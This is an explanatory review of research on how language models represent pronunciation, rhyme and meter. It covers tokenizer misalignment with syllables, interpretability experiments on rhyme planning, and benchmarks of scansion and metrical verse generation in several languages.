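Much of the gap between aligned and misaligned words in the syllable columns may be built into the comparison, so it is weaker evidence that misalignment does harm than it appears. An aligned word has exactly as many tokens as syllables, so a probe that can detect the number of tokens can also give the number of syllables. BERT's embeddings, for example, include each token's position. At 0% depth, before any layer had processed the input, the probe scored 0.999 on BERT's aligned words and 0.404 on its misaligned ones.

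This shortcut doesn't exist for phonemes, where the gap is much smaller in the larger models and even reverses at some depths in Mistral 7B. The phoneme scores are also hard to interpret because Liao and Shi numbered the phonemes from 1 to 39 and trained a regression to predict the numbers, which treats phoneme 12 as close to phoneme 13 even if they sound nothing alike. They acknowledge that generating the phonemes one by one would suit the task better, but that would take a more complex probe, which might itself learn pronunciation. The low scores don't mean that the models know few pronunciations.

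The distance also counts any word of two or more syllables as misaligned if the tokenizer keeps it whole, as tokenizers often do with common words. If "open" is a single token, for example, one of the three gaps between its letters has a syllable break but no token break. Yet Suvarna and colleagues found that models pronounced whole words better than split ones.

Liao and Shi suggest that loanwords partly explain why tokenizers split some words in places that don't match their syllables. A database of related words across languages has more than 30 entries for "musical", including "muzikál" in Czech and "musikaali" in Finnish. They conjecture that such variety leaves words with unusual letter sequences, which BPE joins without regard to syllables. For every tokenizer they checked, misaligned words had more relatives in other languages than aligned words did. But words shared by many languages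 also tend to be long, and a long word has more places where a split can miss a syllable boundary, while a one-syllable word in one token is always aligned. Liao and Shi describe most of their evidence as correlational and leave the cause open.

### Why don't better probes mean better answers?

Liao and Shi asked models directly whether pairs of words rhymed and found that putting slashes between the letters didn't reliably improve the models' answers. If separate letters make rhymes easier to detect inside a model, they should also help it answer these questions.

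The answers may have failed to improve for several reasons. The probe was trained on labelled examples and used the layer where the information was clearest, while the model's answer has to come from the last layer. Models have also seen few questions about words written like "n/i/g/h/t". And if the slashes helped the probe partly by exposing word length, there was no reason to expect the answers to improve. Whichever explanation is right, the result adds to the doubts about re-encoding as a test for rhyme.

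Training a model to write the sounds down first did help. Liao and Shi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model a little further) on 3,000 general conversations and 1,200 examples about sound, of which 200 were on rhyme, 500 on syllables and 500 on phonemes. In the rhyme examples, the answer gives both words in IPA and compares their endings before stating whether they rhyme. In many of the general conversations, Liao and Shi marked one or two words and put the IPA for those words at the start of the answer. For example, the answer to a question about how many leaves a tree drops in February if it loses seven a day gives the pronunciations of "every" and "leaves" before multiplying 7 by 28.

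The fine-tuned model did better on all three sound tasks, even with words it hadn't seen during fine-tuning. Its scores fell slightly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (from 69.9% to 68.8%), and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (from 65.3% to 64.4%). Misaligned words stayed harder than aligned ones, so the training helped the model work around the tokenizer's splits but didn't remove their effect.

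About 1,200 examples are far too few to teach a model how English is pronounced. The model must have already had most of that knowledge, and the training mainly taught it to write the knowledge out and use it. This fits an earlier result, in which Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on rhymes for common words in normal spelling, without IPA, and its score on rare words barely moved, from 15.6% to 15.8%. The comparison isn't clean because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that writing out the pronunciation first matters more than practice at rhyming.

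A more radical fix would be to change the tokenizer. *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026) describes tokenizers that work on IPA instead of ordinary spelling. Across 24 languages, they divided text better than matching tokenizers built on spelling, especially for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Developers can't easily switch a finished model to a new tokenizer, though, because its embeddings were learned for the old vocabulary.

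### Getting the knowledge out

Prompting alone can have a similar effect to fine-tuning. Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), in *P-CoT*, reran PhonologyBench on 12 models, most of them newer, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried plain questions, questions with a few solved examples, and prompts written as a lesson in which a teacher defines the task and guides a student through the same examples step by step.

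Mistral 7B found correct rhymes for common words 26.8% of the time when asked plainly, 28.5% with three solved examples, and 71.6% when the prompt presented the same three examples as a lesson. GPT-4o rose from 73.0% to 86.0% on common words and from 50.7% to 60.0% on rare ones, which is almost exactly the human level in the original study. A prompt can't teach a model how to pronounce words that aren't in the prompt, so these models knew much more than their answers to the plain questions showed.

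The scores for writing pronunciations understated the model's ability. The test accepts only an exact match with its reference, and IPA has several conventions. Three ordinary examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on common words from 51.6% to 79.3%, probably by showing it which convention to follow. The low pronunciation scores of 2024 may partly have the same cause.

Syllable counting improved less consistently. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 21.1% to 57.4% with the lessons, but GPT-4o stayed close to 20% with every prompt. Counting the syllables in a sentence requires adding many small numbers without error, so a model with accurate information about how each word sounds can still get the total wrong.

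Chinese allows a cleaner test, because a character at most hints at its pronunciation and no model has separate letters to work from. *Phun-Bench* first tested whether models could write characters in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and they generally did better than people. It then took well-known four-character idioms, replaced characters with others that sound the same, and asked for the original. People got nearly all of these right.

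GPT-4o recovered the original idiom only 61.8% of the time, although it could write the altered version in pinyin 99.6% of the time and name the idiom from the pinyin 94.6% of the time. Doing those two steps in turn would have given about 94%, so the model had the knowledge it needed but often failed to combine it in a single step. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 97.7%.

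Rhyme shows the same pattern. GPT-4o succeeded 82.7% of the time when asked to write a sentence that rhymed with a given one on its last syllable, but only 7.2% of the time when the last two syllables had to rhyme. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.0% and 84.8%. On a related task, choosing which word sounds most like another, DeepSeek-R1 often converts the words to pinyin in its written reasoning, breaks each syllable into its parts and compares them one at a time. Tokens that hide letters can't explain GPT-4o's trouble with rhyme here, since Chinese characters aren't made of letters.

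Even a model that accepts audio may still compare words by their written pronunciation. *Phun-Bench* also gave recordings of the words to one such model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The model did better than some text-only models, but in many cases it first transcribed the recordings and then compared the pinyin.

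## How does a model arrive at a rhyme?

A rhyme word comes last in its line, but the words before it have to lead up to it. Someone writing a couplet can choose the rhyme first and then write the rest of the line to fit. A language model writes from left to right, one token per forward pass, and can't go back to change a word.

A model could reach a rhyme in two ways. It could write most of the line without regard to rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could represent a rhyme word internally before the line begins and choose the earlier words to fit, which they call planning. Both can produce the same couplet, so to tell them apart, researchers have to examine the model's internal state, change part of it and see how the output changes.

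### Rabbit or habit?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvised its rhymes.

To make the model's activity readable, they trained a second network that approximates it using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features contributed to "rabbit". Several important ones were active on the newline, the token for the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features active on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with "eet", "it" and "et", and these activated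 features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the earlier words as well as the rhyme. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. This is the best evidence for planning, because if the model had improvised, those features would not have influenced its choice of "like".

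They also injected features for words that didn't fit the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time, so a planned word can override the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

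These results show that a model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the examples they chose to present were successes.

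In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the carrot experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe the original's internal activity in words and another to turn such descriptions back into activity. The description of the model's activity on the newline mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted the edited description into activity, and used the result to shift the model's activity on the newline. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the changed line is better evidence than the description.

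### Steering toward another rhyme

Few researchers could repeat Anthropic's original experiment, because it needed a private model and an expensive second network. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested nearly all of them in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

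Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as the "-ing" family of "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 lines from each family to work out how to change the rhyme and kept the other 20 for testing.

Suppose a first line ends in "-ing" and they want the second to end in "-ight". They record the model's internal activity at the end of each of the 85 "-ight" lines and average it, then do the same for the "-ing" lines. The difference between the averages gives a steering vector:

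v = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each line, and the factor of 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. They add v to the model's activity at one token of a test line, in one layer, and let the model write the second line as usual. They tried every layer at both the last word and the newline, and kept the combination that worked best.

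For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues measured the effect on the rhyme by sampling the second line 50 times for each test line and counting how many samples ended in the intended rhyme family. If changing the activity at the end of the first line changes the rhyme several words later, the model must have used that activity to choose the rhyme, which they call forward planning.

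In backward planning, the earlier words of the second line prepare for the rhyme. One test for this removes the first line and the last word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every". Nothing in the remaining text requires a rhyme with "brick". If the model still completes the line with "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than chance would predict, the earlier words of the line must make that rhyme more likely. A second test compares the model's predictions for each token of the second line with and without steering, to see how early they diverge.

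Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more consistently than their base versions. When steered at the last word, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct rhyme. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed worst without steering. Every model beat chance on the fill-in test, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to the original one. The planning scores also rose with size and instruction tuning. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and already present in models with 1 billion parameters.

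The fill-in test can't fully separate rhyme from meaning, because many "-ight" words, such as "light", "night" and "bright", are related in both. A second line on the same subject might end in "light" even if the model wrote it without planning for a rhyme, and a steering vector could carry the subject along with the sound. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by rebuilding families in which one word ended too many of the lines, but they couldn't remove it entirely. Their test on questions avoids the problem. When they steered a model from an answer like "eye" toward one like "heart", it switched more often from "an" to "a", which it has to choose before writing the noun.

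### When does the model use the rhyme?

Steering at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than it appears. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its representation is a bit like changing the word itself. A model that improvised, looking back at that word only when it needed a rhyme, would also switch to the new rhyme.

Steering at the newline is more revealing because a line break has no sound, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier tokens. It had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026) found much the same in *Where's the Plan?* using a different method. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied the internal activity at one token from the second run into the first. After one swap, the model followed the "fright" line with "and hoped that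 someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line used the new rhyme when they replaced the activity in every layer.

| Model | Swapped at the last word | Swapped at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, but the contrast at the newline is too large to be chance. Size alone doesn't explain it, since Llama 3.1 70B is the largest model in the table. The tokenizer can't explain it either, because Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B use the same one.

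Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family. In some of those models, swapping the newline had almost no effect, so those models apparently held information there that they didn't use.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters produce a rhyme. The rhyme has little influence on how a model begins the second line. A few words before the end, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active. The model then attends to the end of the first line, copies the rhyme sound from there and picks a word that fits. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these end-of-line features early, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens early.

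They also found little backward planning. They steered a model toward a new rhyme and gave it two unfinished lines to complete, one it had written under steering and one it had written normally. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so the steered line hadn't prepared for it any better. This test may understate the planning, because the steering stayed on while the model completed the lines and could have forced the rhyme in both. The fill-in test that Maar and colleagues used doesn't have that problem, which may be partly why they found more planning.

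Small models seem to improvise even with the original prompt. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found one group of features for pieces of sound like "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last token. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the newline in any of four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word there usually made it the first word of the next line without changing the rhyme.

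These findings are easier to reconcile if planning is a matter of degree. Most of the open models store the rhyme sound at the end of the first line but use it only to choose the last few words of the second. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads (the units that carry information from one token to another) that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected word choice only near the end of the second. Choosing "golden light" instead of "joy will sing" takes some planning, but much less than building a whole line to end in "rabbit".

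### A sound or a shared token?

Maar and colleagues found that the words in a rhyme family don't usually share a final token. If they did, the steering vector might just replace one token with another, and we would learn nothing about sound from the experiment. Among the paper's rhyme words, 72% are single tokens in Gemma 2, 67% in Gemma 3, and 51% in both Llama 3 and Qwen3, and the words that are split usually have different endings. In Gemma 2, nearly all the words that rhyme with "rare" are single tokens. The exceptions are "fla-ir", "g-lare" and "des-pair", and only "despair" ends in a token that is also a word in the family.

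They then repeated the analysis using only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model. The results hardly changed, which suggests that splitting a word does little harm here. Single-token words were slightly easier to rhyme, perhaps because they are more common.

Some models might also rhyme better because their embeddings already group words by sound. To test this, Maar and colleagues compared the embeddings of final tokens within and across rhyme families. They used cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The pattern was much the same in nearly all the models, so it can't explain why some rhyme better. Only Gemma 3 1B differed. Its embeddings were unusually dissimilar within families, yet its instruction-tuned version still rhymed better than the base versions of Llama and Qwen. However, overall similarity is a crude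 measure, because sound may occupy only a small part of an embedding.

More direct evidence comes from individual features. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after the first line of a couplet, where a rhyme is due, but not on the newline after the second line. Maar and colleagues used this feature and a similar one for "-eep" to steer the model's rhymes. After a line ending in "weep", the steered model produced an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

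Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 represents a rhyme with separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. For the rhyme in "stayed" and "laid", it combines a feature for the vowel with one for the "d". These features respond to word fragments with several spellings, so they track sound and not just letters. In the carrot couplet, the sounds that match "rabbit" span two words, "grab" and "it". Lindsey and colleagues found features for the "ab" sound as well as the ending, which suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined sounds from separate tokens.

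McLaughlin and colleagues identified an attention head in Llama 3.2 1B that carries information about sound from the word to be rhymed to the position where the model outputs its answer. For "clean", the head promoted tokens that included a Hindi one pronounced "een". When they disabled this head and two similar ones, the model stopped answering with whole-word tokens and instead produced a first letter and then an ending, such as "l" and "ush" for a rhyme with "plush". The results didn't always rhyme. The model may therefore have a second way to find rhymes, based on spelling.

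These results show that a model that reads subword tokens can represent the sound of a rhyme, which isn't in its input, and use it to choose a later word. They provide much less evidence about rare words. The ten rhyme families all have common, short endings, such as "-ake", "-ip" and "-oat", and the training and test lines probably share many of their last words. Even the split words, such as "glare" and "despair", are common enough for a model to have learned their pronunciation. Separate features for vowels and consonants could in principle represent a rhyme that rarely appeared in training, but the model would first need to represent the sound of the first line's last word. For an invented word, it would have to infer that sound from the tokens. None of these experiments tested invented words, so they can't show whether models build new rhymes from sounds or mostly rely on rhyme families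 learned in training.

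## How well can models scan and write metrical verse?

Meter depends on every syllable in a line, while rhyme depends on only the last few sounds. Most of Shakespeare's sonnets are in iambic pentameter, which has five feet, or small groups of syllables, to a line. An iamb is a foot with a weak syllable followed by a strong one. The usual marks are x for weak and / for strong, according to the language site Dead Language Society.

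| Foot | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable | Shall | I | com- | pare | thee | to | a | sum- | mer's | day? |
| Meter | x | / | x | / | x | / | x | / | x | / |
| Natural speech | / | x | x | / | x | x | x | / | x | / |
| Tokens | Shall | I | compare | (same token) | thee | to | a | summer | (same token), 's | day, ? |

The meter is the abstract pattern of the whole poem, while the row below it shows one natural way to say this line. The two differ in the first foot and at "to", a word few people would stress even though it has a beat in the pattern. Some researchers test scanners on the pattern and others on the spoken stresses, so their scores aren't always comparable.

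The last row assumes a tokenizer that keeps each of these words whole and, like GPT-2's, splits off the "'s". The line then has ten syllables and ten tokens, but only by coincidence. "Compare" and "summer" are each one token with two syllables, while the "'s" and the question mark add two tokens and no syllables.

### What a scanner has to know

| Needed for scansion | Example | Does English spelling show it? |
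|---|---|---|
| Number of syllables | "compare" has three vowel letters but two syllables | Partly |
| Stress within a word | "compare" is strong at the end, "summer" at the start | Hardly ever |
| Stress of one-syllable words | "to" is weak in "thee to a" but can be strong elsewhere | No |
| Elision (dropping or merging a syllable) | "th' embattled plain" | Only if the poet or editor marks it |
| Permitted variation | a line may open with a strong syllable | No |

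These items also depend on each other. Agirrezabal, Alegria and Hulden (2017), in *A Comparison of Feature-Based and Neural Scansion of Poetry*, give the example of Shakespeare's line "Grant, if thou wilt, thou art beloved of many". It opens with a strong syllable and adds a weak one at the end, both common departures from the pattern. The line fits the meter only if "beloved" has two syllables. In his line "Enjoyed no sooner but despised straight", "despised" needs three. Both words end in "-ed", so a reader has to use the meter to count the syllables, as would a model that sees every letter.

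### Programs that scan

Rule-based programs scan English verse by looking up each word in a pronouncing dictionary, which lists its syllables and stresses. They estimate these for words not in the dictionary, treat small words like "to" as unstressed, and pick the standard meter that best fits the resulting stress pattern.

Agirrezabal and colleagues compared two such programs with programs that learn from scanned verse. Some of the learning programs used clues chosen by people, such as neighboring words, parts of speech and dictionary stress. Others were neural networks that learned their own clues from the characters in each word. The English data had 78 poems with about 1,100 lines, and the Spanish data had about 135 sonnets with almost 2,000 lines. The table gives the percentage of syllables and whole lines that each method scanned correctly.

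| Method | English syllables | English lines | Spanish syllables | Spanish lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeuScansion (rules) | 86.8 | 26.2 | | |
| Scandroid (rules) | 89.8 | 43.0 | | |
| Best program with chosen clues | 91.4 | 55.3 | 93.4 | 57.0 |
| Neural, syllables with word boundaries | 93.0 | 61.4 | 98.7 | 88.8 |
| Neural, whole words | 89.4 | 44.3 | 99.0 | 90.8 |

Line scores are much lower than syllable scores because a single wrong syllable makes the whole line count as wrong. If errors were independent, 93% accuracy per syllable would leave only 48% of ten-syllable lines fully correct. The best English line score is higher than that, so the errors must cluster in difficult lines.

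In Spanish, the network that read syllables got 88.8% of lines right with word boundaries and 63.7% without them. Subword tokens mostly preserve word boundaries, since tokenizers usually split text at spaces.

In *Predicting metrical patterns in Spanish poetry with language models*, de la Rosa, Ros and González-Blanco (2020) fine-tuned BERT-type models, which read subword tokens, on 6,558 lines of Spanish sonnets. The best, RoBERTa large, got 93.1% of 1,401 test lines fully right, against 96.2% for the rule-based program Rantanplan. RoBERTa is an English model, and its vocabulary presumably cuts Spanish words into fairly arbitrary pieces. Yet even its smaller version scored 87.4%, well above a Spanish BERT at 72.7%.

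So subword tokens don't prevent a model from learning where the stresses fall. But the task was easier than full scansion, because every line counted as eleven syllables. The model only had to mark each position as stressed or unstressed, without working out the number of syllables.

### When the spelling leaves out the meter

Modern Turkish spelling omits information needed to scan Ottoman court poetry. The poetry's meters depend on syllable weight, not stress, and a syllable is heavy if it has a long vowel or ends in a consonant. Poets wrote in the Arabic script, which records long vowels, and scholarly editions mark them too, but modern Turkish spelling mostly doesn't. In "bi-vefanun payı" ("at the feet of every ingrate"), the vowels of "bi", "fa" and "pa" are long, but the modern spelling doesn't distinguish them from short ones.

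*A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry* (Tiryaki, 2026) describes a program that scans poems from their modern spelling. For each word, it proposes up to five scholarly spellings and assigns each a probability. It then lays out every reading of the line that these spellings allow, including readings where a final consonant carries over to the next word. It scores the readings against 14 meters, using learned probabilities for each kind of license a poet may take. It picks the meter that best fits the whole poem and then the best reading of each line in that meter.

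Tiryaki built a corpus of 52,000 lines and trained the program on 18,282 of them, giving it only the meter of each poem and no scanned lines. The test used poems by poets who were not in the training set. The table shows the percentage of poems whose meter each system identified and the percentage of 500 lines it scanned without error.

| System | Poems: correct meter | Lines: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
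| Earlier rule-based scanner, with restored spellings | 98.9 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.1 | 40.0 |
| Neural network reading single letters | 97.8 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.9 | 63.6 |
| Tiryaki's program | 99.9 | 77.6 |
| Tiryaki's program, given the scholarly spelling | 99.9 | 90.6 |

Naming a poem's meter is nearly solved, because the whole poem provides many clues and a few misread lines hardly matter. Scanning each line is much harder. Giving the program the scholarly spelling removed 13.0 of its 22.4 points of error, so more than half of the error came from information that modern spelling leaves out.

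The network that read single letters did worse than Claude Opus 5.5, which reads tokens. The two differ in far more than their input, but access to letters clearly wasn't enough to do better. The score for Opus 5.5 may be slightly too high, since it was one of three language models that produced the reference scansions. But those models were given the scholarly spelling and the correct meter, which made their task easier, and Tiryaki accepted 95.5% of the 200 lines checked by hand.

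### Asking language models to scan

Portuguese verse tests a similar skill, because neighboring vowels often merge across words. Calegario and Valença (2026), in *Who Can Scan a Verse?*, asked 24 models to divide 500 lines into poetic syllables and mark the stresses. The best model without special training, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the reference exactly on only 25.8% of lines, even with three solved examples in the prompt.

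That figure understates the model's ability, because an exact match requires every syllable, stress mark and hyphen to agree with the reference. Opus 4.6 scored 86.8% on a more tolerant measure of syllable division that ignores notation. It marked stress correctly on 94.4% of the syllables it separated correctly. It had more trouble with merged vowels, recovering 67.6% of the syllables that span two words. In "Verdade, que entre vós se há confundido", for example, it merged "que en" but not "se há".

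Calegario and Valença suspect that the mismatch between tokens and syllables contributes to these errors. However, the spelling also has a space between "se" and "há", so a model that read single letters would still need to have learned that the vowels merge.

None of the nine reasoning models tested on ten lines got an exact match. Several ran out of tokens before finishing their answers or used the wrong notation, so this isn't good evidence that reasoning harms scansion. Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning, so its score doesn't show how well it could do with it.

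For English, Glaser gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one scanned sonnet as an example and asked it to scan Shakespeare's Sonnet 129. It scanned the most regular lines well but had trouble with lines that open with a strong syllable. In "Mad in pursuit and in possession so", it correctly labeled the first foot strong-weak but wrongly extended that variation to the rest of the line, which returns to the usual pattern. One sonnet is too small a sample to estimate how often this happens.

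Recognizing a poem's form is easier than scanning its meter. Walsh, Preus and Antoniak found in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (2024) that leading models identified fixed forms such as sonnets and sestinas with surprisingly high accuracy in tests on more than 4,100 expert-labeled poems. But a reader can often recognize a sonnet by its fourteen lines, and a sestina by its repeated words, without hearing the meter.

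### Writing in meter

Early chat models wrote regular verse by default. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) judged samples by hand and found that over 60% of the GPT poems were mainly iambic, compared with just under 40% of the human poems. The share was almost 74% for GPT-3.5 and about 53% for GPT-4. They attribute this difference to GPT-4 being better at avoiding iambs when the form called for something else. Open models were less reliable. In *Zero-Shot Metrical Poetry Generation with Open Language Models*, Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira (2024) noted that the models' poems didn't always satisfy the metrical constraints in the prompt.

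Glaser found that GPT-4o's pentameter was too regular. In a collection of more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century verse, 41% of lines contain three weak syllables in a row, like "thee to a" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Only 5% of GPT-4o's unrhymed lines do. About 30% of unrhymed eighteenth-century lines contain the sequence strong-weak-weak-strong, usually at the start. GPT-4o used this sequence less often when asked for that kind of variation.

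Glaser takes this as a sign that the model lacks awareness of sound. But a model that stresses nearly every second syllable must have learned a good deal about where stresses fall, even if only from stock phrases. The rigidity looks more like a habit. When Glaser fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from *Paradise Lost*, the model varied its pauses and let sentences run across line ends, while still keeping to ten syllables. When it was only told to write like Milton, the same model tended to pause after the fourth syllable and stopped at the end of each line. The training pairs contained no stress marks, and fine-tuning did not change the tokenizer.

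Familiarity may matter for syllable counts too. Glaser reports, without giving success rates, that models can reliably write haiku with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, but not a variant with 6, 8 and 6. If that's right, tokenization can't explain the difference, because it hides syllables equally in both forms.

Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026), in *POEMetric*, asked 30 models for poems with the same form, meter, rhyme scheme and theme as 203 human poems. A program then checked each poem's meter and rhyme. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.47, where 1 would mean that every poem passed. The check is strict. Li and colleagues used a similar program to select the 203 human poems that followed a regular pattern from the 1,309 they had collected, so most of those 1,309 would have failed too. The scores also don't separate meter from rhyme, and some of the weaker models failed because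 they gave ballads the wrong rhyme scheme.

Klumpp (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry*, assessed meter and rhyme separately. Klumpp had five models translate all 154 of Shakespeare's sonnets into German and used a program to measure how far each line departed from iambic pentameter. Telling the models to preserve the form improved both meter and rhyme. When GPT-4o also revised its translations to improve the form, its meter was about as close to the pattern as that of five published human translations, though its rhymes remained worse. The revised translations also had more ungrammatical phrases and some lines that made no sense. GPT-4o could therefore produce the meter, but had trouble getting the rhyme, grammar and sense right at the same time.

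An outside check can help more than the model's own revisions. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina also asked models to write short Greek poems with particular types of rhyme. Calegario and Valença report that fewer than 4% of the poems were valid when the models worked alone, but 73.1% were valid when a program with built-in knowledge of Greek pronunciation checked the drafts.

### Generators that use letters or meter codes

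Some poetry generators write one character at a time instead of using longer tokens. One of them, ByGPT5 (2023), also takes the desired rhyme and meter as input. Calegario and Valença cite ByGPT5 as evidence that character-level models can outperform token-based ones on poetry. They also cite CharPoet (2024), a character-level generator of classical Chinese poems that followed required formats much better than GPT-4.

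CharPoet writes one character at a time, and each Chinese character normally stands for one syllable, so it can control the length of a line directly. Counting is harder for a model that writes tokens, since a token may contain several characters. The result is little evidence of how well CharPoet handles sound, and *Phun-Bench* notes that it doesn't handle rhyme. CharPoet was also built for this kind of poetry and GPT-4 wasn't, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from writing in characters.

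PoeLM (2022) puts codes for syllable count and rhyme in front of the text. Its developers computed these codes for ordinary prose, so they didn't need labeled poems. Once the model is trained, a user can request verse by supplying the codes for the desired form. As Glaser points out, nobody has done the same for English meter, where a code would have to describe the stresses as well as the number of syllables. Deep-speare, a sonnet generator from 2018, also treats meter as a separate part of the task.

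These systems show that explicit information about form helps, but they don't isolate the effect of tokenization. A newer Arabic generator, *Shaer* (2026), also takes a meter as input, and its developers use a classifier to estimate the probability p that each verse is in that meter. They combine the results for n verses with a geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean penalizes a single bad verse heavily. Four verses scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.74 but a geometric mean of 0.58.

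### How much of the difficulty comes from tokens?

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Galician, a language related to Portuguese. In *Automatic Metrical Scansion of Poetry in a Low-Resource Setting*, Ruiz Fabo, Alonso and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models from the same family: ByT5, which reads bytes, and mT5, which reads subword tokens. They used 3,487 hand-annotated lines for training and validation, and tested the models on another 800. With the neighboring lines as context, ByT5 got the stress pattern right in 93.5% of lines and mT5 in 91.1%, a difference of about 19 lines. GPT-5.2, which they prompted with 20 examples but didn't fine-tune, reached 68.1%.

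Reading bytes therefore helped, but far less than training on the task did. The gap between the two models could be wider on ordinary text. In this test, the input already had slashes between the syllables and a mark on each stressed one, which gave mT5 much of the information that tokens normally hide.

The Portuguese results don't have this limitation, since the models there received ordinary text. GPT-4.1 matched the reference on 9.2% of lines with a few examples in the prompt, and on 82.4% after Calegario and Valença fine-tuned it on 7,040 scanned lines. Some of this gain came from learning the notation. But its recovery of merged syllables, which they scored ignoring stress marks and hyphens, also rose from 53.9% to 96.2%. The reference comes from a rule-based program, so the model may have learned that program's peculiarities along with the meter. Even so, its tokens contained enough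 information for it to learn to match the reference on most lines.

Training on more verse helps models scan, even when that verse has no scansion marked. De la Rosa, Perez Pozo and colleagues (2023), in *ALBERTI, a Multilingual Domain Specific Language Model for Poetry Analysis*, trained a multilingual BERT further on 12 million lines of poetry, keeping its vocabulary unchanged. They then fine-tuned both the original model and the new one on scanned lines. The extra poetry raised the share of lines scanned correctly from 35.7% to 49.3% in English and from 39.5% to 56.3% in German, but only from 88.2% to 91.2% in Spanish. Spanish had 7,327 scanned lines for training, compared with 708 in English and 775 in German. The Spanish lines are also more uniform, so the number of examples doesn't explain the whole gap between languages.

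With enough examples, a subword model can learn to scan English verse very well too. Glaser trained T5 on more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century pentameter, and it reproduced 96% of the scansions in a test of 1,000 lines. Those scansions came from a program, so the score measures how well T5 imitates that program, and only in one meter.

Models also need enough examples to learn rare patterns. In Galician verse, two vowels that would usually merge across words sometimes stay apart. Only 107 training lines contained this pattern, and ByT5 got 36.2% of such test lines right, compared with 34.4% for mT5 and 78.1% for a rule-based program. Seeing the letters made little difference when the models had too few examples.

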